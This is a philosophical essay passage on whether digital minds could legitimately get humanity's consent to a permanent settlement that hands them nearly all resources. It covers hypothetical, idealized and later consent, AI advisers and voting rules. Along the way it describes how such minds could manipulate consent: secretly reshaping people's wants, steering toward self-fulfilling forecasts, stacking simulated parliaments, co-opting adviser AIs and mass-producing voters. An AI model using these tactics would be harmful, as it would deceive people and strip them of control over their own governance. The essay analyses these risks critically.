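One could object that only her commitments then matter. Enoch tests this with a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who believes as firmly as anyone but would give in and ask for blood if he were awake and close to death. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion, but his hypothetical answer counts for it. Enoch doesn't know which should win, and takes this as a sign that both matter. A digital mind that reported only how people would vote on the settlement would therefore leave out their commitments, which it also needed to know.

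Hypothetical consent cannot serve sovereignty, the other value. When Enoch insists on having the salt, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently in other circumstances. Likewise, he thinks no claim about what someone would have agreed to can override a refusal of sex. He argues that a dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, because its people would have no say.

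Enoch allows that some mild guesswork may be compatible with respecting a person's sovereignty. If a composer makes an obvious slip in a score, a performer who corrects it may be respecting her decision. But if the composer is present and insists it is not a slip, the performer cannot claim to be respecting her sovereignty by changing it.

People may also care about being asked. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend a book to anyone who asked but would resent someone who took it without asking. Many people might likewise sign the settlement if asked, and be rightly furious if digital minds imposed it. The settlement takes away people's final say over how their lives are governed, so their sovereignty is more at stake than in almost any other decision. Hypothetical consent would be more useful in emergencies. If a digital mind had a few milliseconds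 to shut down a power grid and prevent an explosion, nobody could answer in time, and it could do no better than make a good guess at what people would want.

### How well can anyone predict a patient's choice?

Doctors who cannot ask a patient usually ask the family. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (people who decide on a patient's behalf) answered questions about hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

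Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use surveys to estimate which treatment a patient would want from what people with similar characteristics want. Nathaniel Sharadin objected that such evidence is about a group, not the patient, and that we should hesitate to rely on it, as a court should hesitate to convict someone on statistics alone. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own emails and medical records. This partly answers Sharadin's objection.

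A personalized model would still learn mostly from what patients wrote while they were well, and healthy people are often wrong about how illness will feel. The 68% figure has a similar limit, because the studies compared the surrogates' guesses with patients' answers about imagined situations, and patients might want something different in real ones. Some patients also care more about who decides than about whether the decision matches what they would have chosen. A woman might prefer her husband's guess to a more accurate one from a machine. The designers could try to predict that preference too, but respecting it might mean not using the predictor.

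When a patient is unconscious, a more accurate prediction of what they would agree to is useful because the alternative is someone's worse guess. If people are awake, a digital mind can ask them instead.

### The fully informed adviser

Digital minds might instead appeal to idealized consent, which is what people would agree to if they knew more or reasoned better. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates why this is attractive. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he picks box A. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B would not help Fred by giving him box A, because he picked it to get the diamond.

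The simplest theory of this type is that something is good for a person if she would want it with full information. But a fully informed person would not want to look up when a film starts, because she would already know, while a real filmgoer needs to. To avoid this mistake, the philosopher Peter Railton imagined a person, A, and a fully informed, perfectly rational version of him, A+. In a 1986 passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's circumstances. A+ would want A to check the film times.

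Railton offered this as an account of what is good for someone, not of what others may do to her. So even if A+ were infallible, his judgment would support only the claim that the settlement was good for people, not the claim that anyone had a right to impose it. Many philosophers also doubt that A+ could judge what is good for A.

A person's idealized self may be too different from her actual self to show what is good for her. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Connie Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman upsets her friends by freely pointing out their faults. To understand fully how they feel, her idealized self must have empathy that she lacks, and she may not be moved by what someone so unlike her wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self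 wants her to.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes another problem. What the adviser wants for the ordinary person depends on the adviser's attitude to that person, and a perverse adviser might want a life of leisure for himself and hard work for his ordinary self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was meant to define. Shemmer proposes instead that an adviser should give only advice that the person could in principle reasonably accept. If she cannot follow the reasoning herself, someone she has good reason to trust must be able to see why the advice is justified. Under this rule, digital minds could not rely on an idealized version of humanity whose reasons only digital minds could check.

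Another objection is that the adviser's verdict may depend on the order in which it learns things. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. A post by crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong explains his reasoning. Some lives can be judged only from the inside, so the adviser would have to live them, but living one life may make it impossible to experience another without bias. Someone who spent fifty years governing and then fifty years under the settlement might find the settlement stifling, while if she lived them in the opposite order, she might find governing a chore.

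Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and finally remembers them all. He doubts that suddenly remembering a life gives a fair view of what living it was like, and he thinks the process might drive the adviser insane. An adviser who had known perfection might also conclude that its ordinary self was better off dead. Rosati doubts that such an adviser is possible. She thinks someone who could appreciate from within both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness would be too much of a chameleon to prefer either.

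Norlin replies that Rosati shows only how hard such a person is to imagine. He also suggests a weaker requirement, for example that the adviser know everything the person is capable of knowing. This avoids the worst difficulties and resembles what good doctors try to give patients. But since the person is capable of knowing all this, they could be told it and then asked.

### Extrapolating humanity

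The most ambitious version of idealized consent covers all of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should predict what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had "grown up farther together", and act on those wishes where they converged. He also wanted the AI to make this prediction in the way people would want it made.

Unlike Railton's theory, this is a method for an AI to find out what people value, so it could be useful without being exactly right. According to crazy88 and a co-author, it still inherits some of Sobel's objections. For example, a person's idealized self at thirty may disagree with her idealized self at sixty, and choosing either seems arbitrary. The two writers suggest a model inspired by Nick Bostrom, in which the AI simulates many versions of a person, developed from different starting points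 and along different paths, and lets them vote and trade as in a parliament. In a comment on the post, a defender of the idea replies that there can't be too many voices, though a computer can model only so many.

The parliament settles disagreements, but someone must still choose its members. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the paths led to madness. A digital mind that wanted a majority for the settlement could fill the seats with versions who had grown up under it.

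*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* questions whether people's wishes would converge. A hunter-gatherer may care about hunting well and becoming chief, while a modern computer scientist may care about an abstract mathematical puzzle. The scientist's interests depend on a culture the hunter never knew, so it is unclear which cultural influences count as knowing more and which merely replace one set of wants with another. Under the proposal, the AI would act only where wishes agree, which partly answers the objection. But people's wishes might agree on avoiding extinction and little else, in which case the method would give no guidance on the settlement.

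The idea's supporters have since become more cautious. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes it as something that should be attempted only with an extremely advanced AI, and only by people who are extremely confident they can make that AI pursue complicated goals. But people who could be that confident would not need protection from the digital minds.

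### A prediction that makes itself true

A doctor who predicts what an unconscious patient would say does not change the answer by predicting it. But when a digital mind can shape what people want, what they would agree to depends on what it does next. The figures below are invented.

| What the digital minds do before asking | Share of people who would sign |
|---|---|
| Ask next month, in plain words | 20% |
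| Wait ten years, while people hear independent arguments on both sides | 35% |
| Wait ten years, while digital minds supply most of people's teaching, entertainment and company | 90% |

Even if every forecast in the table is exactly right, the claim that people would agree to the settlement is true on the last path and false on the others, so we learn nothing from it until we know which path the speaker means. A digital mind that wants people to agree can choose the path where its forecast is 90%, follow it, and then cite its perfect record of prediction. Greater accuracy makes this problem worse, because a mind that predicts badly cannot tell which path will lead people to agree.

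Idealized consent has the same weakness. People can become better informed in many ways, and if Sobel is right that the order in which they learn things affects what they would agree to, a digital mind that chooses the order can choose the result without giving them any false beliefs.

People could limit this by fixing the path in advance, for instance by allowing only forecasts of how they would answer a neutral question today. The digital minds could then no longer pick a favourable path, but there would be little reason left to forecast, because anyone can ask people a neutral question today. Alternatively, people could count a predicted yes only if they would give it on every reasonable path. A transfusion for an ordinary unconscious patient would easily pass this test. The settlement in this example would fail it, and the digital minds would have good reason to dispute which paths were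 reasonable.

### Approval after the fact

Instead of relying on what people would have agreed to, a digital mind could act first and seek their actual consent later. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that consent can justify an act even if it comes afterwards. On his view, the attitude behind consent is the attitude of not minding the act, which means giving up any claim to compensation. This differs from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. The owner may be glad of the result and still demand payment for the bag. For Chwang, someone who dislikes what another person did but lets it pass is a clearer case of consent.

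Chwang defends later consent by arguing that every objection to it applies to earlier consent too. Critics object that a person might be struck by lightning before she can approve. Chwang replies that chance can also mislead someone about consent already given, as when a meddler convinces a surgeon that a patient had agreed when she had refused. If a reasonable expectation excuses the surgeon, it should also excuse someone who drags a stranger back from an unsafe bridge, expecting him not to mind.

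Critics also ask what happens if people keep changing their minds. Chwang admits that he has no general rule, and that preferences from more lucid moments do not always take priority. He imagines a creature that has always liked its red hat. For five minutes it becomes unusually lucid, decides that the hat is demeaning and orders that nobody ever let it wear the hat again. It is unclear whether others should obey, and equally unclear whether a brief period of idealized reflection should govern the rest of a human life.

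Chwang is firmer about brainwashing. He gives more weight to the opinion a person held beforehand than to the one she holds afterwards, so Ana's present contentment cannot excuse what the digital mind secretly did to her. This does not cover Clara, who never had an earlier opinion. For people like her, Chwang relies on how the approval came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas a man held back from an unsafe bridge can still think about what happened. Chwang leaves it to others to work out which causes of approval are legitimate. Good schools that never mention governing would be among the hard cases.

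A general reason supports his verdict on Ana. People look to a person's later approval because it seems to be an independent judgment on what was done to her. Approval produced by the shaping is not independent, and any defect in the shaping carries over to it. Relying on it would be like accepting a reference that the applicant had written. Her approval could still count if she would have given it without the shaping, but the evidence for that must come from elsewhere, such as people the digital minds had not influenced.

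Later approval may not justify some acts, even when it is untainted. Chwang discusses a seducer who ignores refusals because his partners always consent afterwards. He accepts the intuition that this is rape, and suggests as an explanation that, where sex is concerned, a refusal usually outweighs consent given at another time. Enoch argues that sex has this special status because it is important to have the last word over one's own body. If having a say over how one is governed is important enough, a refusal of the settlement should have similar weight, even if people later approve of it.

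### What a near-perfect predictor would lack

Suppose a digital mind never shaped anyone's wants and could predict with 99.9% accuracy whether each person would accept a settlement. Among eight billion people, it would still be wrong about eight million, and it could not tell which ones without asking. If it imposed the settlement on everyone it expected to accept, the people it wrongly included would have to convince a mind with an almost perfect record that it was wrong about them.

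Raising the figure to 100% would not turn a forecast into permission. Consent is something a person does, and when asked for it she can also ask questions, demand ten times the share or agree only if her neighbours do. A forecast that she would accept 0.01% does not show that she would have settled for it if she had been able to negotiate. The digital minds would also know what she would have demanded, and they could use that knowledge to offer her as little as possible.

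Asking also gives people a check on the predictor. A surgeon who is sure a conscious patient will agree still has to ask, and if the patient refuses, the surgeon was mistaken and the operation is called off. Digital minds that acted on their forecasts alone would leave people no way to prove them wrong.

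## Can a trusted adviser make up for what people do not understand?

Asking for consent protects people only if they understand enough of what they are agreeing to. A full account of the settlement might describe the economies of millions of star systems and take more than a lifetime to read. But people often agree to things they only partly understand, such as an operation or a will, because they trust a doctor or lawyer who knows more. Humans might be able to rely on an AI adviser in the same way when digital minds make them an offer.

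### How much does consent require people to understand?

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp define informed consent as an autonomous authorization. A person gives it only if she acts intentionally, understands what she is authorizing and is free from controlling influences. Nobody understands everything about an operation, so Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial understanding. But a patient who has a false belief about a relevant fact still acts less than fully autonomously.

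Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill take a less demanding view in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), treating consent as a waiver. Surgeons normally must not cut people open, and a patient who consents sets that rule aside for one purpose. She needs to understand which rule she is waiving, not everything that may follow. The surgeon must tell her the truth in words she can follow and give her a way to judge whether he deserves her trust.

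By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, hardly anyone could consent to the settlement. On the waiver view, people could consent if they understood that they were permanently giving up their say over everything except the human share. But one reason a patient needs to understand only a little is that her waiver is narrow. If the surgeon also takes a healthy kidney to sell, other rules still protect her. People who signed the settlement would give up their say over most of the rules themselves, so they would have little protection against whatever they had failed to understand.

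In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor (2024) rejects the assumption that ignorance makes people less autonomous. He describes Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knew raccoons only from Disney cartoons and thought they were a few inches long. When Seamus saw one in America, he called the police to report a monster. Taylor argues that whether Seamus directed his own action depends on facts about Seamus, while whether his belief was false depends on facts about raccoons. Like Bromwich and Millum, he argues that deception is different because it lets the liar control the decision. A doctor who in good faith gives a patient false information about a drug does not control the decision in this way.

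Taylor argues that ignorance can still defeat consent. Suppose a woman believes that nobody should ever deliberately break human skin. She agrees to a biopsy because she thinks it means putting a tube down her throat, and her doctor does not notice the mistake. She acted autonomously but did not consent to the incision. For Taylor, consent fails if a person does not know some fact about the event itself that would have made her refuse, but not merely because she was unaware of a better alternative.

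One could object that a driver with the wrong map controls the car but not where he ends up, and that people value self-direction partly because they want to get where they are going. Taylor can answer that the driver still directed his own attempt. The disagreement is then partly about the word "autonomy", but his distinction is useful for the settlement because honest digital minds could leave people's autonomy intact and still fail to get their consent. If the promised good life turned out to include drugs that dull grief, anyone who would have refused because of the drugs would not have consented to it. Almost everyone would probably find some such reason to refuse in an agreement that covers nearly everything, so Taylor's view may be too strict, as Bromwich and Millum thought Dougherty's was.

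### What research volunteers understand

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, a meta-analysis by Tam and colleagues, provides a human baseline by combining studies of how well volunteers understood the trials they had joined.

| What participants understood | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
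| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Possible risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Researchers were comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| At least one specific risk, which they could name | 54.9% |

Volunteers understood placebos and randomisation (assigning treatments by chance) especially poorly, and their understanding had not improved in thirty years. *Patient understanding and acceptability of an early lung cancer diagnosis trial* describes patients who thought doctors had chosen their group on medical grounds, although patients and members of the public had helped design the materials.

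In *The reality of informed consent*, a review of patient comprehension, the share of participants who knew that taking part was voluntary ranged from 53.6% to 96% across studies. One study found 85% among urban participants and 21% among rural ones. Nearly all the questionnaires tested what people remembered, in one case five years later, so some people may have understood more when they signed.

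Better explanations can help. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) write in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* that current forms are long, legalistic and too hard for many readers. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* reviewed 20 studies that compared electronic consent with paper forms, and none found that electronic consent worsened overall understanding. But these improvements concern facts that fit on a page. If about a quarter of volunteers do not understand that they can leave a study, clearer writing alone is unlikely to make the settlement understandable.

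### Why people can rely on a doctor or a lawyer

Doctors, lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, agents with a duty to act loyally in the interests of the person they represent. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) give two reasons why the law imposes this duty. People cannot be experts in everything, so they entrust their bodies or money to others, which makes them vulnerable. They also cannot write a contract that covers every situation. A trustee's client does not list which shares to buy, so the law requires the trustee to invest prudently and lets a court review the decisions afterwards.

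Incomplete contracts become a bigger problem when nobody can foresee what an agreement will lead to. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) imagine an actor who lets a company train a speech model on her voice to narrate audiobooks. The same model could later produce political endorsements in her voice. More disclosure would not have helped much, because nobody could have listed every possible use. The settlement would leave far more unspecified than the actor's agreement does.

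Relying on a professional changes what a person has to understand. A patient does not need to know how an anaesthetic works if she has good reason to trust the anaesthetist. Four features of professional life give her that reason, but they only partly apply to an AI adviser.

| What supports trust in a professional | Human lawyer | AI adviser on the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Must avoid conflicts of interest | Depends on developers' ability to make it loyal, and on whether it gains from the deal |
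| Competence | Has a licence and a record of past cases | Has a record on tasks that people can check, but none on settlements |
| Liability | Clients can sue, and regulators can end the lawyer's career | Clients can sue the company that runs it, while courts still have power over that company |
| Dismissal | Clients can hire someone else | Clients can switch, but may lose an adviser that knows them well |

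Loyalty is the hardest of these to secure. A lawyer should not advise a client to sign an agreement that would profit the lawyer's business partner. A digital mind acting as an adviser might belong to the group that receives 99.99% of all resources, or care about that group. People would need evidence that it did not expect a share for itself or want the rest of the group to have one.

Liability and dismissal also work best when the client will have more decisions to make. A client who gets bad advice about one investment can find another adviser for the next. Under a permanent settlement, she might discover her adviser's betrayal only after losing the power to do anything about it.

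### Obedience or best interests?

A loyal adviser also needs to know whether loyalty means obeying people or making decisions in their best interests, a question Richards and Hartzog raise in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). Benthall and Shekman report that Richards and Hartzog favour best interests for technology companies, because users cannot understand how complex systems work and so cannot give complete instructions. For example, an email provider might keep deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident.

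The choice between an obedient adviser and a best-interests adviser matters most if digital minds have already changed what the client wants. Suppose a digital mind secretly removed Ana's interest in governing, and she now tells her adviser to accept the settlement. An obedient adviser would accept it, and a best-interests adviser might refuse. But an adviser that can overrule Ana whenever it thinks her wants are defective has the same power that made the digital minds dangerous. The adviser would do better to tell her what it knows about how her wants changed, advise against signing and follow her decision, as a lawyer may advise a defendant not to plead guilty and still enter the plea. It could go further only if she had authorized that earlier.

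### Proposals for AI advisers

The legal scholar Jack Balkin wanted to extend professional duties to companies that hold personal data. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, points out that a doctor or lawyer who uses a client's secrets against her can face a lawsuit. An online company with no special legal relationship to its users owes them only what its terms of service promise, and it may reserve the right to change those terms. Balkin (2015) adds that clients have to trust professionals because they cannot easily monitor them, and that users of many online services are in a similar position.

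In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen warn that this approach could make people complacent about the power of the largest companies and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. The warning applies to the settlement too. If digital minds promised to use what they knew about humans only for humans' benefit, people might stop asking whether anyone should have so much power over them.

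Benthall and Shekman apply fiduciary duties to the design of AI systems. A designer should identify the setting in which the system will act and whom it serves, assess their interests, and decide how to combine those interests when they conflict. The system must then be loyal to those interests and careful in pursuing them. Getting the people it serves to agree to its terms is not enough, because a system trained only to earn clicks can learn to present choices in a way that gets uninformed consent, even if nobody intended this.

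Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect most AI agents that shop, search and negotiate for people to serve the companies that already dominate these activities. These platform agents could favour their owners' products, and they would have as much information about their users as a close friend does. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose agent advocates, which would act only for the user and run on the user's own device or in a private cloud. To make this possible, they want capable AI models that anyone can run, affordable computing power, shared technical standards, and rules to stop dominant companies from shutting the advocates out.

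By this standard, an adviser on the settlement would have to run on machines that the digital minds did not control. Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, and that a company that builds advocates may later decide to profit from its users instead.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest requiring people to use guardian AIs when they deal with extremely persuasive systems. A guardian could assess the other side's arguments before its client hears them. This would help Ben, who heard only true arguments that a digital mind had selected to get him to sign. His guardian could find the arguments that the digital mind left out.

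### When the adviser is weaker, and when it is stronger

A guardian much weaker than the digital minds might miss an important omission, or the digital minds might win it over. Kapoor and colleagues worry that agents could manipulate one another or collude. They propose credentials that certify what an agent is and who answers for it, and independent clearinghouses that check transactions. Users could also tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar ability. But the human side may have no one as capable as the digital minds, and then this rule would prevent any settlement.

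Someone would need to check a more capable adviser. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar problem about treaty bots. Every way of dividing the work requires humans to have an ability they may lack.

| Who designs the adviser | Who inspects it | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and digital minds together | Both | Humans cannot detect flaws that the digital minds have hidden |
| Digital minds | Humans | Humans cannot detect hidden flaws |
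| Humans | Digital minds | Humans cannot design a capable enough adviser |
| Humans | Humans | Humans cannot design a capable enough adviser |

Bostrom and Shulman discuss all of these except the case in which digital minds design the system and humans inspect it. They think a group could more easily trust a system built for its own use, because its members might have confidence in everyone who worked on it. Humans could build an adviser this way without showing it to the digital minds, because an adviser needs to satisfy only its client, whereas a treaty bot must satisfy both parties.

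The adviser would then probably be weaker than the digital minds, but it might not need to match them. Checking a claim is often easier than producing it, and an accountant can find a false entry in the books of a far cleverer businessman. The adviser could also tell people to reject any term it could not assess. Digital minds that wanted an agreement would then have a reason to propose simpler terms, such as a trial of a few years with a list of promised services. This rule protects people from bad deals better than it helps them accept good ones, because the adviser would also reject good deals it could not assess. Even an adviser that understood every term could fail to foresee what the terms would do to human life over several centuries.

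People who choose a stronger adviser might compare several. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that non-experts could rely on chains of trust. One person might trust a university that has verified one AI system, and another might trust a religious body that has verified a different one. If the systems are honest and agree, both people have reason to accept the conclusion. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that verifying an AI's honesty is difficult, particularly if the AI can think strategically.

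Agreement among advisers is strong evidence only if they could fail independently. Suppose each of three advisers has a one in ten chance of secretly favouring the digital minds. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. If all three are copies of one model, the chance is still one in ten, so their agreement is no better evidence than the advice of one.

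People would also do better to build their advisers before the digital minds offer a settlement. Bostrom and Shulman point out that each side in a dispute has reason to support an accurate AI before anyone knows what it will conclude, because each expects to be right. Once the offer is public, those who want to sign and those who want to refuse will each prefer an adviser that agrees with them.

### Does the adviser shape its client?

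An adviser that talks to someone every day may influence her more than the digital minds do. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) describes a risk, identified by Nathaniel Sharadin, that a film service can make its own predictions come true. If the service keeps recommending a type of film that a viewer only moderately enjoys, she may come to like it more, since people tend to like what they see repeatedly. Benthall and Shekman advise against letting a fiduciary system keep learning its goals from the people it serves while it is operating, because it could manipulate what it learns.

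Warning the client about this may not be enough. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that people may be unable to resist a social robot's influence even when they know how it works, just as they form attachments to film characters they know are fictional. In one experiment they cite, a robot that adapted its requests to people's cultural backgrounds got them to help it for nearly 30% longer. They think robots with bodies influence people more than characters on a screen do, so the effect may be weaker for an adviser that only writes. But a sympathetic manner could still lead people to accept advice for reasons unrelated to its quality.

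Villiger also thinks an honest and accurate AI adviser can help with easy choices, in which a person could in principle rank the options herself. It might find a better treatment or estimate a risk more accurately. In hard choices, neither option is better, but they are not equally good either. Someone choosing between medicine and philosophy may have to commit to one by deciding what kind of person to be. Villiger thinks she can adopt a reason that an AI suggests if she recognizes it as a reason herself, but she cannot simply commit to whatever the AI recommends. An adviser that could foresee which reason she would adopt might still make the choice for her.

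Villiger argues that AI cannot make transformative choices rational, because people can value the outcomes properly only by living through them. To help a woman decide whether to become a parent, an AI could use the experiences of similar people to predict how much she would value parenthood, but the prediction would reflect those people's values. It could instead use her own writings and habits, but she has never been a parent, so these would not contain her values about being one. Villiger doubts that it would help her to talk to a simulation of herself as a parent, since the simulation would only imitate the experience.

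The first part of this argument seems too strong. Patients rely on other people's reports of a drug's side effects, and nobody thinks this makes their choice irrational. A woman would have good reason to use predictions about people like her if they were reliable. But this reply is less useful for the settlement, because nobody has lived under it. Advisers would have to rely on rough comparisons, such as retirement or life under a benevolent ruler.

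Villiger also argues that accurate predictions would not be enough. Even if an adviser knew exactly how the settlement would change someone's values, that person would still have to weigh their present preferences against those they would acquire. Villiger regards the choice of weights as a normative question that prediction cannot answer. An adviser could explain the competing views and what each implies, but if it chose the weights without telling them, it would have made the decision for them.

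People who refuse also do not know what they are giving up. An adviser could still point out that they can usually accept later, whereas a permanent settlement cannot be undone. It could recommend a trial, so that some people could report what life under the settlement was like. Their reports would be better evidence than any simulation, but the trial might change what they valued, so the adviser would have to help others decide how far to trust the reports.

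## Who could consent for humanity, and for people not yet born?

Good advice could help a woman make up her own mind about the settlement, but her answer would resolve very little. If she refuses and the settlement goes ahead, she loses her say anyway. If her refusal blocks it, everyone who wanted the very good life is denied it. Medical consent avoids this problem because a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one.

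The digital minds could let each person choose whether to give up their share of resources. Someone who refused might keep one eight-billionth of everything, the same share that each person who agreed gave up. But a say over the future is more like a vote, which matters only if the voters have the power to decide something. If nearly everyone else gave up their say, the person who refused would still have a vote, but in a body that no longer governed anything.

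### Unanimity, majority and representatives

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) claims that nobody can come under another's political power without his own consent. Locke argues that a majority can still bind people who voted against it, because everyone who founds a community must agree to join it, and by joining they accept that the majority will decide from then on. He thought it "next to impossible" to get everyone's consent to each later decision, since illness, business and conflicting interests would always get in the way.

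Humanity has never made that first agreement. People belong to separate states, so on Locke's view a majority of the human race has no obvious authority over the rest. Even within a community, members give the majority only the power needed for the purposes they united for. Locke also argued that a legislature cannot transfer its lawmaking power, because the people only delegated it. By that reasoning, neither a world referendum nor a vote in every parliament could authorize the settlement.

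The remaining option is to require unanimous consent, which would almost certainly block the change. If one person in a million refused, that would be about 8,000 people. Some might refuse on principle, and others to be paid for changing their minds. A scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives individuals a similar veto, through a taboo on highly capable AI acting autonomously in any way that affects people without their prior agreement. Taken literally, the taboo would forbid much harmless activity, because even a new bakery affects the bakery next door. A workable rule would have to cover only effects that people have a right to refuse, and people disagree about what those are.

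| Rule | Who can lose | What the losers keep |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Everyone who wanted the settlement, if one person refuses | Their present lives, their say and the chance to ask again |
| Majority of adults | Almost half the voters | The promised good life, without a say |
| 90% of adults in every country | Up to a tenth of the voters, or everyone in favour if one country falls short | As above, depending on which side loses |
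| Agreement between governments | Anyone whose government signed against their wishes | The promised good life, and a government that can no longer undo the deal |

Roughly three in ten living people are under 18, so a bare majority of adults would be only about 36% of humanity. If representatives decided instead, the group could be far smaller. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that in England's Revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred decided who would rule nearly ten million people.

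People accept losing an ordinary vote partly because they may win the next one. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) bases democratic legitimacy partly on citizens' ability to withdraw their consent while a government is in office. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that legislatures can delegate power to unelected central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies and take the power back. A permanent settlement would remove the ability to take power back, and the gap in intelligence between humans and digital minds would make monitoring harder.

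The digital minds might also claim votes, since the settlement affects them too. Bostrom and Shulman warn that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. Otherwise the side with more computers could quickly create enough voters to outvote humanity. Denying digital minds the vote would prevent that, but it would leave humans to decide alone about beings whose interests may matter as much as their own.

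### Does staying count as agreeing?

Few people ever expressly agree to obey their government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts Socrates' argument, in Plato's *Crito*, that his long residence in Athens amounted to an agreement with its laws. Locke called this tacit consent and, in a passage quoted by Essential Scholars (2022), attributed it to anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or even just travels on its highway.

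Hume replied that staying shows consent only if a person believes he has a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day cannot simply leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board when he would drown if he jumped off. People born under the settlement would be in much the same position, and if it covered every reachable place, they would have nowhere else to go.

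The philosopher A. John Simmons set out the conditions for tacit consent in 1976. When the chair of a board proposes a new meeting time and asks for objections, silence counts as agreement only if the members know that it will, have time to object, and can do so easily and without terrible consequences. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* describes a case in which silence would not count, because a member who wants to object must cut off an arm at the elbow. Simmons concluded that few citizens, if any, have consented to their state either expressly or tacitly.

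The digital minds could try to meet these conditions by announcing that anyone who stayed silent for a year would count as having consented. That would be more honest than inferring consent from residence. It would still not meet the conditions if people who refused lost medical care they had come to depend on, and it could not cover anyone born after the deadline.

Simmons's conclusion also helps the digital minds' case. If almost nobody has consented to any existing state, it seems unfair to require the digital minds to get everyone's consent. Hume accepted that consent is the best foundation for government but thought it so rare that there must be others, and many philosophers now justify governments by the benefits they provide or the quality of their institutions. The digital minds could claim to offer both. But existing governments can fall or reform, and a bad one leaves other countries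 free to do better. A permanent settlement for the whole species would have neither safeguard, which is a reason to hold it to a higher standard than an ordinary government.

### The consent of a whole people

The law on indigenous peoples has the most developed standard for a group's consent to proposals from a far stronger party. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) forbids states to relocate such a people without its free, prior and informed consent. Before approving projects such as mines on a people's land, states must also consult that people's own representative institutions in good faith in order to obtain this consent. A Philippine law of 1997 defines the consent as a consensus reached under customary law and free from external manipulation.

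This standard suits the settlement better than medical consent does, because it treats a community as the party that decides, and it covers timing and manipulation as well as information. Its record is mixed:

- In 2013 India's Supreme Court asked village councils in the Niyamgiri hills to consider a planned bauxite mine on a mountain sacred to the Dongria Kondh people. Indian forest law, rather than the Declaration, gave the councils their role. All twelve rejected the mine, and the government then refused permission.
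- In the Philippines, Subanon people complained that the council of elders that had approved a mine on their sacred mountain did not represent them.
- In 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Australia that people had used for some 46,000 years. The traditional owners had signed an agreement with the company years earlier, before excavations revealed how important the site was. A parliamentary inquiry heard that the company had considered four plans, three of which would have spared the shelters. The owners said it had told them of only one.

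The Indian villagers' refusal held because a court and a government had authority over the mining company. At Juukan Gorge, the company had state permission, and the owners had no effective way to reopen the question when the facts changed. Many governments also deny that the standard gives a people a veto. Canada's Supreme Court said in 2004 that the duty to consult Aboriginal groups, which the court based on Canadian law, does not give them a veto.

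No court could overrule digital minds that controlled nearly everything, so they would respect a refusal only if they chose to. Humanity as a whole also has no institutions through which to answer them. Asking thousands of peoples separately would respect their differences but give each a veto. The digital minds could also exploit any dispute over who speaks for a people, as the Subanon believed the mine's supporters had done.

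### How long can a generation bind the next?

Even if every living person consented, their future children would not have. In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that nobody seemed to have asked whether one generation may bind another. In that letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". According to *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, a usufruct is a right to use something without damaging its substance, as a tenant may use a house.

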